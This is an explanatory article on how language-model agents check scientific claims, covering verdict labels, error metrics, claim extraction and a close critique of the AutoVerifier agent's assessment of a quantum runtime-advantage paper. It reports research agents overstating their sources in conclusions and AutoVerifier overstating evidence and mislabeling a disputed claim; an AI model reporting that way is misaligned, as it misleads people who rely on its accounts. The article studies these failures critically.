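# How reliably language-model agents check technical claims against the literature

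## What it means to check a technical claim

Checking a technical claim means comparing a statement about a method, a measurement or a natural process with evidence and deciding whether the evidence supports it. Peer reviewers have always done this by hand. Since 2020 researchers have also built software for it, and much of the newer software consists of agents, which are language models that work in several steps and can use tools such as search or code execution. An agent may read a paper, list its claims, look for evidence in the paper and elsewhere, and give each claim a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted". Other systems call a model only once. Here, a "checker" is anything that assigns verdicts, in one step or many.

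### Claims and evidence

The usual definition of a claim comes from *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the task and a set of test claims called SciFact. It defines a claim as a statement about one aspect of a scientific entity or process that a reader can verify from a single source. "The R0 of the novel coronavirus is 2.5" qualifies (R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects). A statement that the government should make people stand six feet apart does not, because it is an opinion. Under this definition, a sentence about how far virus droplets travel and how long they stay in the air should be split into two claims, because one can be right and the other wrong. A claim also has to make sense out of context. In *SciClaims*, a system for biomedical texts, Ortega and Gómez-Pérez (2025) had a model grade extracted claims on eight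 yes-or-no questions, and claims failed most often on whether a reader could understand them on their own.

Evidence is the part of a paper that a reader can inspect, such as a theorem, an equation, a table, a figure or an experiment. *PaperCritic* (2026), a project that trains models to review papers, lists these in its instructions and does not count the abstract, the list of contributions or the concluding summary as evidence on their own. In *AutoVerifier*, Du, Dinh and colleagues (2026) rank evidence in five levels, from strongest to weakest: measurements on a physical system, simulations, theoretical estimates and proofs, citations of someone else's result, and an author's unsupported assertions. This ranking suits claims about hardware, which is where they tried it. It suits mathematics poorly because it places proofs below simulations, although a proof is the best evidence for a theorem.

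SciFact doesn't meet the *PaperCritic* rule, since all of its evidence comes from abstracts. It uses abstracts because annotators can label them faster than whole papers, more than 60% of them contained the evidence, and earlier attempts to label full papers had produced low agreement. But a checker that reads only abstracts is comparing claims with the authors' own summaries, which can also overstate the results, as James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RIGOURATE*.

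Evidence also seldom uses the same words as the claim. One SciFact claim is that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies, and the matching abstract reports a longer life span in *Drosophila*. A checker has to know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly to recognize the abstract as evidence.

### The three verdicts and their variants

SciFact's labels are SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOINFO, and most later systems keep them under slightly different names. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) offers a model three answers: "Support" and "Contradict", each reserved for clear cases, and "Not Enough Evidence" for everything else. These labels mean supported, refuted and undecided, where "undecided" means that the evidence does not settle the claim, not that the claim is half true.

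Similar labels can mean different things in different systems. When a checker searches and finds no evidence for or against a claim, the claim is undecided by the definitions in *ElementCheck* (2026). Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, count it as refuted if the search was thorough, because they place the burden of proof on the claim. When there is good evidence on both sides, the claim is also undecided in *ElementCheck*, but *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) has a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence, and *FactReview* (2026) has a "Questioned" status for evenly balanced evidence.

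Some claims hold only in a weaker form. *Peerify* (2026) uses the label "partially supported" when a claim says a method outperforms all baselines (the existing methods used for comparison) but it outperforms only most of them. A checker with three labels has no equivalent label, so comparing refutation rates between systems is of little use without reading how each defines its labels.

### Four questions about one claim

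"Is this claim supported?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ for the same claim.

A checker can examine whether a paper's own evidence supports its claim without consulting other sources. Machine-learning authors often call a method "state of the art", meaning better than anything before it, because its average score is slightly higher. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public benchmarks. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one implication that readers draw from such a claim did not hold, for instance that the gain is large enough to matter or consistent across tasks.

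Checking citation support means determining whether a cited source supports the claim, which is separate from whether the source exists. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) had two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judge biomedical claims from memory and cite papers. Of their 335 citations, 327 pointed to real entries in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. A model from another family judged 3 of the 327 relevant. One citation for a claim about headache and cognitive impairment led to a paper about getting appointments at a health centre.

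*Does the literature as a whole support it?* In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) include the claim that drinking alcohol reduces cancer risk. One abstract indicates a lower risk of thyroid cancer, but most of the evidence they collected goes against the claim. Someone who cites the thyroid study to support the claim is citing real findings but misreporting the literature. This question takes much more work to answer than the previous two. Wadden and colleagues thought a proper answer would require a systematic review by a team of experts, so SciFact has labels only for single pairs of a claim and an abstract. Ai and colleagues did build a test set for this question, ProClaim-eval, from databases maintained by experts.

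The literature can support a claim that is false. Physicists once reported that the nucleus niobium-86 has a long-lived excited state with a half-life of about 56 seconds, and later work showed that the state does not exist. A checker that surveyed the literature between the two reports could have correctly answered "supported". Ai and colleagues, who use this case, write that scientific literature "does not constitute ground truth", and *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), a survey of the field, lists outdated evidence among the difficulties specific to science. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing for truth, because its task is to judge whether each of 8,400 claims about materials is scientifically feasible. Sometimes, though, only a new measurement can settle whether a claim is true.

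Anyone testing a checker has to pick one of these questions. Their choice is built into the reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct, which usually come from human experts. The same checker can do well on labels for one question and badly on labels for another.

### Two rules for accepting a claim

Most claims still have several parts after being split, and the evidence may cover only some of them. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) give two rules for such cases. Here *c* is the claim, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are its parts, and *E* is the available evidence.

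- Closed-world rule: accept *c* if and only if, for every part *c*ᵢ, some set of passages in *E* implies *c*ᵢ.
- Open-world rule: reject *c* if and only if some set of passages in *E* implies that *c* is false. Otherwise accept it.

For example, a checker might assess the invented claim that "method A trains twice as fast as method B and uses no more memory." The paper has a table of training times in which A takes half as long as B, but it has no memory measurements. The checker rejects the claim under the closed-world rule because nothing supports the part about memory, but accepts it under the open-world rule because nothing contradicts that part. If the paper had measurements showing that A needs more memory, the checker would reject the claim under both rules.

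A checker with three verdicts can call a claim undecided. In *ElementCheck*, "support" requires evidence for every part of the claim and contradiction of none, while "refute" requires a contradiction. If the checker cannot verify a part, the claim is undecided. This amounts to the closed-world rule for "supported", with a separate and equally demanding test for "refuted".

The closed-world rule is safer for anyone relying on a verdict of "supported", but it depends on how well the checker has looked. A sound claim fails if the memory figures are in an appendix that the checker never opened. Under the open-world rule, a checker that finds almost nothing will accept almost everything, and vague claims are especially likely to pass because little can contradict them. Language models do not reliably follow either rule. Liu and colleagues found that they tend to check a claim's most prominent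 part and skip the rest.

One remedy is to give part of the decision to a program. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a program blocks a "supported" verdict unless the model has also reported that the evidence covers the claim's assertions. This probably catches careless verdicts, but the coverage report comes from the same model, which can overlook the words about memory both times.

### Counting a checker's errors

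In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, experts label 100 claims and find 70 sound and 30 faulty, counting claims that go beyond their evidence as faulty. A checker then judges the same claims.

| Reference label | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 51 | 7 | 12 | 70 |
| Faulty | 9 | 18 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The checker reported 25 errors, and 18 of them are real. Its precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 18/25, or 72%. Its recall, the share of real errors that it reports, is 18/30, or 60%. The 7 sound claims that it refuted are false alarms. It left 15 claims undecided, an abstention rate of 15%, and 3 of them are faulty.

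The 9 faulty claims marked "supported" are cases of false support. They make up 30% of the 30 faulty claims and 15% of the 60 "supported" verdicts. Either percentage can correctly be called the "false support rate", but a reader who wants to know how likely a single "supported" verdict is to be wrong needs the 15% figure.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure here. The checker gave the right verdict on 69 claims (51 + 18), but a program that always answered "supported" would get 70 right while finding no errors.

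Precision also depends on the share of claims that are faulty. If the same checker, which reports 60% of faulty claims and refutes 10% of sound ones, is given 100 claims of which only 5 are faulty, it finds 3 errors and raises about 9.5 false alarms. Its precision drops to 3/12.5, or 24%. Precision measured on a test set full of errors will therefore be higher than the precision a user gets on mostly sound papers.

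A model can abstain too rarely or too often. In Saglain's test, the reference label for 36% of the claims was "not enough information". The two Gemini models chose that label for 4% and 9% of claims when answering from memory, and for 59% and 70% when given mostly irrelevant abstracts from a crude search.

In older work on SciFact and its successor, precision and recall refer to finding the right abstracts and labelling them correctly, not to finding errors.

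### Overclaims by papers and by checkers

An overclaim is a statement stronger or broader than its evidence. James and colleagues, who study overclaims in machine-learning papers, stress that these statements are rarely outright false, so they score how overstated a claim is instead of labelling it true or false. In a medical example from SciFact-Open, the claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, and the evidence is a study in which women with gynecological cancers lived longer if teaching centres treated them. The broad claim may well be true, but this study does not show it. Such mismatches are common. Wadden and colleagues examined 206 pairs of claim and abstract from SciFact-Open, and in 91 of them (44%) the abstract was narrower than the claim, broader, or about something merely related.

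A checker that answers "supported" to the hospital claim based on that study also overclaims, because a verdict is a statement about evidence. Agents also overclaim when they write up what they have read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored the conclusions in reports by seven systems on a five-point scale, where 3 or more means the conclusion materially overstates the cited sources. Across four sets of research questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions reached that level for GPT Luna 5.6 with web search, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. An automated judge gave the scores, so these figures also contain some checking error.

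### From paired abstracts to agents that search

Before SciFact, automated fact-checking mostly dealt with politics, social media and Wikipedia. For SciFact, annotators rewrote sentences in which one paper cites another into 1,409 short claims, and labelled them against the cited papers' abstracts, which were part of a collection of 5,183 abstracts. Since authors mostly cite papers that agree with them, an expert had to write negated versions to obtain claims that the abstracts refute. SciFact-Open (2022) tested 279 of the claims against 500,000 abstracts, and the systems that had led on SciFact lost at least 15 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. By 2025 Ortega and Gómez-Pérez had used a small version of Llama 3 both to extract claims from a text and to judge them against abstracts retrieved from an index of 4.7 million. An agent goes further, because it writes its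 own queries and decides when it has read enough. In October 2026 Saglain tested two Gemini models on 100 SciFact claims. Each got 62% of the verdicts right when searching PubMed as an agent, compared with 86% and 79% when given the correct abstracts directly. The sample is small and larger models may do better. Some of the gap may not be error, because the agents searched all of PubMed, while the reference labels record what particular abstracts showed. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, no current benchmark follows the full chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, to the reliability of the source itself.

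## A complete check of one disputed claim about quantum computing

In April 2026 Du and colleagues, at Purdue University, published a full run of their agent AutoVerifier on one physics paper. The agent had to decide whether the work it described had achieved "true runtime quantum advantage", meaning that a quantum computer had solved a problem in less time than ordinary computers need. The sources behind the agent's main conclusions are public, so anyone can check those conclusions against them. Nobody on the team had a background in quantum computing, and nobody intervened after entering the question. AutoVerifier can divide its work between models from Perplexity and Google, but the published results come from a single agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Du and colleagues do not name the Claude model.

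### The disputed claim

Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Quantum Advantage with Digital Quantum Optimization*, tested a method called BF-DCQO on IBM processors with 156 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. All six authors work for Kipu Quantum, a German company. Their test problems ask for the lowest possible value of a sum, called the energy:

H(s) = Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ Kᵢⱼₖsᵢsⱼsₖ

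Each variable *s* is either +1 or −1, and each problem fixes the weights *h*, *J* and *K*. With 156 variables there are 2¹⁵⁶ combinations, far too many to try, so a fast method that gets close to the minimum is useful.

BF-DCQO combines ordinary and quantum computing. It begins with a short run of simulated annealing, a standard algorithm that flips variables at random and, as it runs, accepts fewer flips that worsen the solution. A quantum circuit, biased toward the annealing result, then produces thousands of candidate solutions. An ordinary computer keeps the best ones and improves them by flipping one variable at a time. The cycle can repeat with updated biases.

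The paper compares this with longer runs of simulated annealing and with CPLEX, a commercial solver from IBM. It concludes that BF-DCQO reached good approximate solutions up to 80 times faster than CPLEX and, in the best case, more than 3.5 times faster than annealing.

### From 20 claim triples to one verdict

AutoVerifier has six layers, each passing its output to the next. Layer 1 collected 11 sources: the target paper, four supporting papers from Kipu, three rebuttals, two benchmarks and a framework for judging quantum advantage. Only six of the 11 appear in the reference list, so readers cannot look up the other five.

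AutoVerifier's layer 2 extracted 17 entities, such as companies and algorithms, and 20 claim triples from the target paper. It also gave each triple a provenance level, which ranks its evidence from 1 (experimental data) to 5 (an author's assertion). Du and colleagues print four of the triples with the verdicts that layer 3 later added.

| Claim triple | Level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BF-DCQO, executed on, IBM Heron processors | 1 | Supported |
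| BF-DCQO, outperforms, annealing (over 3.5×) and CPLEX (up to 80×) | 1 | Partly supported |
| BF-DCQO, projected to achieve, "several orders of magnitude" | 5 | Overclaim |
| BF-DCQO, requires, annealing before and after the quantum step | 1 | Supported |

The level for the speed claim is too generous. IBM's processors did produce the solutions, and the researchers recorded CPLEX's progress as it ran. But they calculated the other runtimes, allowing 6 microseconds for each annealing sweep (one pass over all the variables) and 100 microseconds for each execution of a quantum circuit. Calculated runtimes belong at level 3, with theoretical estimates. The triple also omits that the comparison covered selected problems.

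Layer 3 compared the triples with the paper's own evidence and found 6 supported, 8 partly supported, 3 overclaims and 3 neutral or descriptive. The paper's "consistency score" is the supported share, 6/20 or 30%, and AutoVerifier uses such scores to decide how much weight to give a source. The measure is crude because it gives no credit for partly supported claims, and each neutral or descriptive statement lowers the score.

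Layer 4 used other publications, mostly two rebuttals from 2025: *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages*, by Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues, and *Comparing Quantum Annealing and BF-DCQO*, by Farré, Ordog and colleagues, who work or worked at D-Wave, a rival quantum company. It also used a later benchmark from Kipu and partners, *The Quest for Quantum Advantage in Combinatorial Optimization*, by Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues (2026). Layer 5 searched for commercial interests, and layer 6 combined everything into a table of hypotheses. AutoVerifier concluded with high confidence that the method runs on real quantum hardware, and it labelled the runtime advantage "Likely Hallucination".

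AutoVerifier recorded the hardware runs as "confirmed" by all sources, which overstates what the sources show. Tuziemski and colleagues did not dispute that the experiments ran on IBM's machines, but they could not observe the runs. AutoVerifier treated their silence as confirmation, following the open-world rule that a claim passes unless something contradicts it. The claim is very probably true, but the evidence for it comes from the researchers who made it.

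### Which of the reported overclaims hold

AutoVerifier listed four overclaims but counted only three in its verdicts, probably because it had classed the 80-fold speedup as "partly supported". The table compares these four overclaims and two other criticisms with the text of the target paper.

| AutoVerifier's finding | What the paper contains | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage rests only on the hardest of 250 problems | 20 problems against CPLEX and 14 against annealing; the single hardest one served to beat both at once | Partly |
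| The 80-fold speedup is an outlier, and the median is about 5 to 7 | Speedups from 2.0 to 84.7, with a median of 6.3 | Yes |
| "Several orders of magnitude" is a projection presented as a result | A forecast without analysis, but worded with "we expect" and "potentially" | Partly |
| No test supports the mention of "industrial-scale" problems | Synthetic problems only; the authors write "could be capable" | Yes, though the wording is hedged |
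| CPLEX ran on a single processor thread | One thread in the hardness tests; 5, 8 and 10 threads on the hardest problem | Partly |
| The authors never ask whether the quantum step contributes | They describe a test meant to answer this | No |

Du and colleagues also say that the abstract and conclusion drop qualifiers found in the methods sections. The abstract partly fits this pattern. It ends by stating that current quantum processors "exhibit a runtime quantum advantage", although the comparison covered only two classical solvers. But it also limits the result to "specific" problems and discloses that hard ones were chosen. Du and colleagues call the pattern a sign of "strategic overclaiming", but comparing wording cannot establish motive.

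The last row of the table is a false alarm. Chandarana and colleagues gave CPLEX the same annealing result that BF-DCQO started from, saying they did this to verify that the advantage came from the quantum component. CPLEX was still usually slower, and they concluded that the quantum step played a dominant role. The test is weak, and AutoVerifier could have criticized it for comparing BF-DCQO with a different solver rather than with a version of BF-DCQO that lacks the quantum step.

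The paper's appendix supports a stronger objection, which Du and colleagues do not mention in their report. Chandarana and colleagues write that on problems with 130 and 156 variables, annealing could not match BF-DCQO's solution quality even with 6 seconds of runtime. This is true only of the best-performing problem at each size. In the full results, the 6-second annealing runs found better solutions than BF-DCQO on 8 of the 10 problems at those sizes, and on 12 of 14 overall. On 6 of the 14, annealing beat BF-DCQO with a 0.6-second run, while BF-DCQO took longer each time. By the paper's own timing, the claim of an advantage over annealing therefore fails on many of its problems, even without considering any rebuttal. A checker that compares claims with tables ought to catch this, but AutoVerifier instead praised the experimental sections for their hedging.

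### The runtime arithmetic

AutoVerifier was right that the runtimes for both the quantum method and annealing are incomplete. Chandarana and colleagues left out the time to compile circuits for the quantum processor, arguing that the problems share a circuit layout and compilation can happen in advance. They also left out about 1.65 seconds of start-up time for annealing. AutoVerifier estimated the omitted quantum overhead at about 2 seconds and concluded that including it would "roughly double" BF-DCQO's runtimes of 0.2 to 2.2 seconds and "largely eliminate" the speedup.

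The doubling is right only for the longest runs:

- At 2.2 seconds, (2.2 + 2) / 2.2 ≈ 1.9, so the runtime nearly doubles.
- At 0.2 seconds, (0.2 + 2) / 0.2 = 11, so the runtime is eleven times as long.

Adding 2 seconds to the median runtime in the CPLEX comparison, which is 1.2 seconds, makes it 2.6 times as long. The record speedup shrinks most because it comes from one of the shortest runs. On that problem, CPLEX took 17.5 seconds and BF-DCQO took 0.207 seconds, a ratio of about 85. With the 2 seconds added, the ratio is 17.5 / 2.207, or about 8.

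Even with 2 seconds added to every BF-DCQO runtime, CPLEX is still slower on all 20 problems, though on two of them the margin is smaller than the half-second interval between recordings of CPLEX's progress. The conclusion that the speedup largely disappears therefore does not follow from AutoVerifier's own figure.

The conclusion can follow from other figures. AutoVerifier gives no source for its 2 seconds. Farré and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from IBM's documentation that allows a fixed 2 seconds per job plus a small amount of time per circuit execution. They apply it to every iteration of BF-DCQO, and most runs in the CPLEX comparison had several iterations. In 2026 Chandarana and colleagues published approximate times for each stage on a newer IBM processor: 0.5 seconds for compilation, 0.8 for submission, 3 for preparation on IBM's server and 2 for returning the data. These add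 up to 6.3 seconds. The next table applies each assumption to the published results for the 20 problems.

| Overhead added to BF-DCQO | Median speedup over CPLEX | CPLEX faster on |
|---|---|---|
| None, as published | 6.3 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 seconds once | 2.2 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 seconds for every iteration | 1.0 | 11 of 20 |
| 6.3 seconds once | 1.0 | 10 of 20 |

These are rough estimates, and the 6.3 seconds come from a different machine and a revised method. Some of the overhead would shrink if the quantum processor and the ordinary computer were in the same building. Still, the answer clearly depends on which delays are included and how often they recur. AutoVerifier flagged the right issue, but the calculation it relied on does not support its firm conclusion.

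It also dismissed the missing start-up time on the annealing side as minor. That 1.65 seconds adds 28% to a 6-second annealing run and nearly quadruples the total for a 0.6-second run. BF-DCQO also begins with annealing, so its runtime should include the same start-up time.

### What the rebuttals measured

AutoVerifier attributed the dispute to differences in how each side defines runtime, which classical solvers it compares against, and how it selects problems. All three are real points of disagreement, but the agent overstated the evidence on each.

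Tuziemski and colleagues asked for the original test problems and received no reply, so they generated 50 of each type and size from the published description. They then ran two classical methods on graphics processors: simulated bifurcation, which follows many trial solutions in parallel, and an optimized version of annealing. Both compared well with the published BF-DCQO results, and simulated bifurcation was faster even where its solution was very slightly worse. The original comparison therefore probably used weak classical methods, although this evidence is indirect because the new results come from different problems. In one comparison, Tuziemski and colleagues picked their best problem to show how easily selective reporting produces an apparent winner.

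Tuziemski and colleagues also did not run BF-DCQO. They argued that its runtime should include every stage, and pointed out that the published times were estimates. AutoVerifier reported this argument as a finding that end-to-end timing "eliminates the advantage", as if someone had measured it. Its wording resembles the October 2025 version of the rebuttal, which called the claimed advantage "unfounded". The peer-reviewed version, *Limits of quantum run-time advantage* (Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues, 2026), says that the advantage "is not observed" under more comprehensive benchmarking.

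To test whether the quantum step helps, Farré and colleagues replaced it with a deliberately poor classical routine that starts from a random solution, goes through the variables once, and flips each one if that lowers the energy. The resulting method, BF-Null, did as well as BF-DCQO or better. AutoVerifier treated this as "direct evidence" that the classical parts of the target paper's method drive its performance.

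But Farré and colleagues tested problems from two other BF-DCQO studies. One set had at most 29 variables, and the other was a 156-variable problem from *Bias-Field Digitized Counterdiabatic Quantum Algorithm for Higher-Order Binary Optimization* (2024), which simulated the earlier iterations on an ordinary computer and used the quantum processor only for the last one. AutoVerifier also described BF-Null as the target paper's annealing steps with the quantum processor removed, but BF-Null has no annealing run before or after it. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the quantum step helps, but nobody has yet removed that step from the target paper's method and measured the effect. Chandarana and colleagues acknowledge that the quantum stage's contribution is also an open question in their 2026 benchmark.

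AutoVerifier's best evidence of a retreat was the same benchmark, from which it quoted a statement that classical solvers "reach or surpass" Kipu's method. That statement applies to only two of the five solvers tested: an enhanced version of parallel tempering (a relative of annealing) and a program running on eight high-end graphics processors. The other three did not match Kipu's method in the same time. One task of AutoVerifier's fourth layer is to detect such partial citations in other papers.

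The benchmark paper does state that its results "do not establish a quantum advantage". But the benchmark tested a revised method on new problems, so this is not a retraction of the 2025 claim, though Du and colleagues call it an implicit one. The abstract of a 2026 invited talk to the American Physical Society, also titled *Runtime Quantum Advantage with Digital Quantum Optimization*, still presents the work as experimental evidence of a runtime quantum advantage.

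### Commercial interests on both sides

AutoVerifier linked useful facts about the paper from company and IBM web pages: one author co-founded Kipu, Kipu sells BF-DCQO as a product called Iskay, and Iskay went on sale two months before the paper appeared. Du and colleagues say that AutoVerifier uncovered "undisclosed" conflicts of interest. That word is too strong. The paper has no statement of competing interests, but all six authors give Kipu as their affiliation on the first page, and the reference list names the product.

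The agent was less thorough with the critics. It rated D-Wave's independence "medium" because the company is a competitor, which is reasonable. It rated Tuziemski and colleagues "high (no affiliation)", but four of those five authors list a company affiliation, Quantumz.io, and all five have co-authored a paper on an optimization solver of their own. This does not make their tests wrong, and "no affiliation" may have meant none with Kipu. But AutoVerifier weights sources by independence, so noting commercial interests on only one side can bias the result. Du and colleagues' reference list also gives two of the rebuttal's authors first names that do not match their initials, a mistake language models often make.

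### What the agent found and what it retrieved

AutoVerifier could identify the overclaims, the median speedup, the omitted compilation time and the fact that much of the method is classical from the target paper alone. In that sense these findings are its own, although Tuziemski and colleagues had already raised the omitted overheads.

Human researchers made most of the case against the advantage. Tuziemski and colleagues supplied the stronger solver, the runtime argument and the criticism of selective reporting. Farré and colleagues devised and ran BF-Null, and the 2026 benchmark added two more strong solvers. AutoVerifier found these works, matched them to the claim and combined them with its reading of the paper, but ran no solvers or quantum circuits itself.

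Good retrieval is useful, since an analyst new to the field could spend days on the same search, but it is a different ability from judging a new result. The target paper appeared in May 2025 and the first of the two rebuttals in September. An agent asked in June would have had neither rebuttal, and Du and colleagues did not test what AutoVerifier would have concluded then. They could have done so by hiding everything published after the target paper. That test is more important than the one they ran, because research funders and intelligence analysts often need an assessment before critics have responded.

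### "Likely Hallucination" as a verdict

AutoVerifier applied the label "hallucination" to a claim that named scientists did make, backed with published data and still defend. In AI research, the word usually means something a model made up, so the label would suit a claim that the agent had wrongly attributed to a paper. A reader of an intelligence summary could easily take it to mean that the results were fabricated, which no critic has alleged. "Disputed" or "not independently confirmed" would be accurate.

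The agent's own confidence figures don't support the label either. AutoVerifier generates several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates how widely they spread, a quantity called semantic entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing. For the runtime advantage it was 0.68. If the answers fell into two groups and the calculation used natural logarithms, which Du and colleagues do not specify, 0.68 corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Agreement between models was one in three, though Du and colleagues do not explain how a run by a single agent produced a comparison of three models. Figures like these indicate uncertainty, for which AutoVerifier has the label "Needs Review". It gave that label to the related hypothesis that the quantum processor contributes to performance,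 which also had high entropy and a contradicting source.

The table of hypotheses is also inconsistent. AutoVerifier marked one explanation, that the advantage is a measurement artifact, as "Supported" with low entropy. If the models were confident that the advantage is an artifact, they should have been equally confident that it is not genuine.

### The evidence for "reliably"

Du and colleagues conclude that AutoVerifier "proves" that language models can "reliably evaluate" emerging technologies, but their evidence is one case. Even if that case was a complete success, it is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a system that succeeds only 5% of the time.

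No quantum expert independently judged the 20 triples, so there are also no reference labels for calculating precision, recall or the number of false alarms. Outsiders cannot easily supply these labels, since the report prints only four of the triples. Du and colleagues present their team's lack of quantum expertise as a demanding test of the system, but it also meant that nobody running the system was well placed to notice when it misdescribed BF-Null or overlooked the annealing results in the appendix.

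Du and colleagues argue that a "naive" tool would probably have trusted the abstract and reported the advantage as achieved, but they did not run one. The obvious comparison is the same Claude model with web search and a one-sentence prompt, which might well have found the same rebuttals. The team also picked a claim it knew was contested, so a program that rejected every claim of quantum advantage without reading anything would have reached the same overall verdict. To tell AutoVerifier apart from such a program, the team would have to include claims that experts consider sound and count how many it rejects.

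## Splitting a paper into claims that can be checked

AutoVerifier reduced a physics paper to 20 claim triples before checking anything. Every checker that works on whole papers needs a step like this, because papers mix results with background, speculation and descriptions of methods. Mistakes in this step are hard to notice later, since the checker never receives the claims that the extractor missed and checks distorted claims as if they were in the paper.

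### From sentences to a list of claims

The extractor first has to decide which sentences to treat as claims. James and colleagues keep only those that present a finding central to the paper's contributions, which excludes background and earlier work. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) goes through a paper paragraph by paragraph and lists every statement that someone could check against evidence, including background statements in the introduction. The narrower list suits a search for overclaims, while the broader one is better for catching errors about other people's work.

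Separating results from speculation depends on small words. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) argues that "may", "suggests" and "is associated with" can be part of what a claim means. Such hedges are nearly universal in most fields, according to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to judge articles from a range of journals. In almost every paper, an extractor meant to produce definite statements therefore risks deleting hedges it should keep.

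Phrases such as "our method" or "this setting" also need replacing with what they refer to. In a test by Ortega and Gómez-Pérez, Qwen 2.5 72B judged that 37% of unedited sentences made sense on their own, compared with 78% of claims that a small Llama 3 model had extracted and refined.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft system that resolves references before it splits a sentence into claims. It puts words it infers from context in square brackets to distinguish them from the original. If a sentence has two plausible readings and the context doesn't settle which is right, Claimify discards it. This is sensible for chatbot answers, which Claimify was built for, but a sentence discarded from a paper could be the main result, so it would be safer to flag it for a person.

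Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could keep splitting down to "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the measured level of support for a text also depends on the splitting method.

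Each claim should also keep a link to its source sentence, so that anyone can recover a qualifier that the extractor dropped. Agents can usually copy that sentence accurately. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested Codex, NotebookLM and Claude on 102 articles and the weather term "Spanish plume". The tools reproduced 100, 94 and 101 quotations word for word, respectively, but were poor at judging how an article used the term. All three found the 18 articles that discuss it substantially, but only 21% to 35% of the articles they put in that category belonged there. Codex had the 21% figure, so it must have put about 85 of the 102 articles in the category.

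### One sentence as a triple and as a full record

AutoVerifier's account of the quantum result can serve as an example. In condensed form, method A was "up to 80 times faster on the hardest of 250 instances, against a single-threaded solver". As a bare triple, this becomes:

method A, is faster than, solver B

The size of the speedup, the words "up to", the choice of hard instances and the single thread have all gone. Putting only the number back, as "method A, is 80 times faster than, solver B", makes matters worse, because 80 now looks like the typical speedup. The original sentence describes a maximum:

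max over *i* in *S* of *t*_B(*i*) / *t*_A(*i*) = 80

Here *S* is the set of instances in the comparison, and *t*_A(*i*) and *t*_B(*i*) are the running times of A and B on instance *i*. A single instance can make this true even if A is slower on all the others. Someone who reads only the triple would expect the ratio to exceed 1 on most instances.

A fuller record keeps the triple and adds the conditions.

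| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triple | method A, is faster than, solver B |
| Dataset | the hardest of 250 instances; unclear whether one or several |
| Metric | running time of B divided by running time of A; unclear what the times include |
| Value | 80, as a maximum |
| Baseline | solver B on one processor thread |
| Scope | instances chosen for difficulty; nothing about the rest, or about B on more threads |
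| Strength | a reported result, without a hedge |
| Source | the exact sentence and its location |

The unclear entries are useful because they give the checker something specific to look up. Looking them up in the quantum paper would also have exposed an error in the baseline, because CPLEX used several threads on the hardest problem.

The triple that Du and colleagues print for this claim keeps "up to", but it combines the comparisons with CPLEX and with annealing. Its verdict of "partly supported" therefore doesn't show which comparison wasn't fully supported.

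### How a lost qualifier becomes a wrong verdict

Suppose a paper's authors write that their results "suggest that method A may transfer to larger models", but the extractor records "method A transfers to larger models". The checker finds no experiment on larger models and wrongly reports that the paper overclaims. The extractor introduced the overclaim by dropping "suggest" and "may".

An agent can keep a claim's hedge and still misjudge the claim. AutoVerifier's triple for the quantum paper's forecast included the word "projected", but the agent still counted the forecast as an overclaim.

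Losing a condition can also make compatible papers seem to contradict each other. For example, a second paper might report that solver B, running on 16 threads, is faster than method A on most of 50 random instances. The bare triples are "A, is faster than, B" and "B, is faster than, A", so a checker that compares them will conclude that one paper is wrong. The full records have different instances and different baselines, so both results can be true, and such records conflict only where their conditions overlap.

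The same omission can lead a checker to mark a claim as supported when it isn't. Given "method A is faster than solver B", the checker may find one table row where A is faster and accept the claim for every case.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes the verdict on a claim. They took claims that four extraction methods had drawn from Microsoft Copilot's answers, wrote a second version of each with as much context as possible, and had GPT-4o search for evidence on each version and judge it. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. Some of these differences may be due to the separate searches, which can return different pages even for similar claims.

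One way to protect qualifiers is to give the checker rules for them. *SciLens* (2026), which checks scientific claims against tables and figures, treats words such as "all", "only" and "best" strictly, because one counterexample refutes a claim that uses them. It judges "usually" or "slightly" by the main trend in the data. It treats statistical terms such as "significant" as central only if the claim uses them. "Up to" would need its own rule, because one example can establish an "up to" claim and a weaker result elsewhere doesn't refute it.

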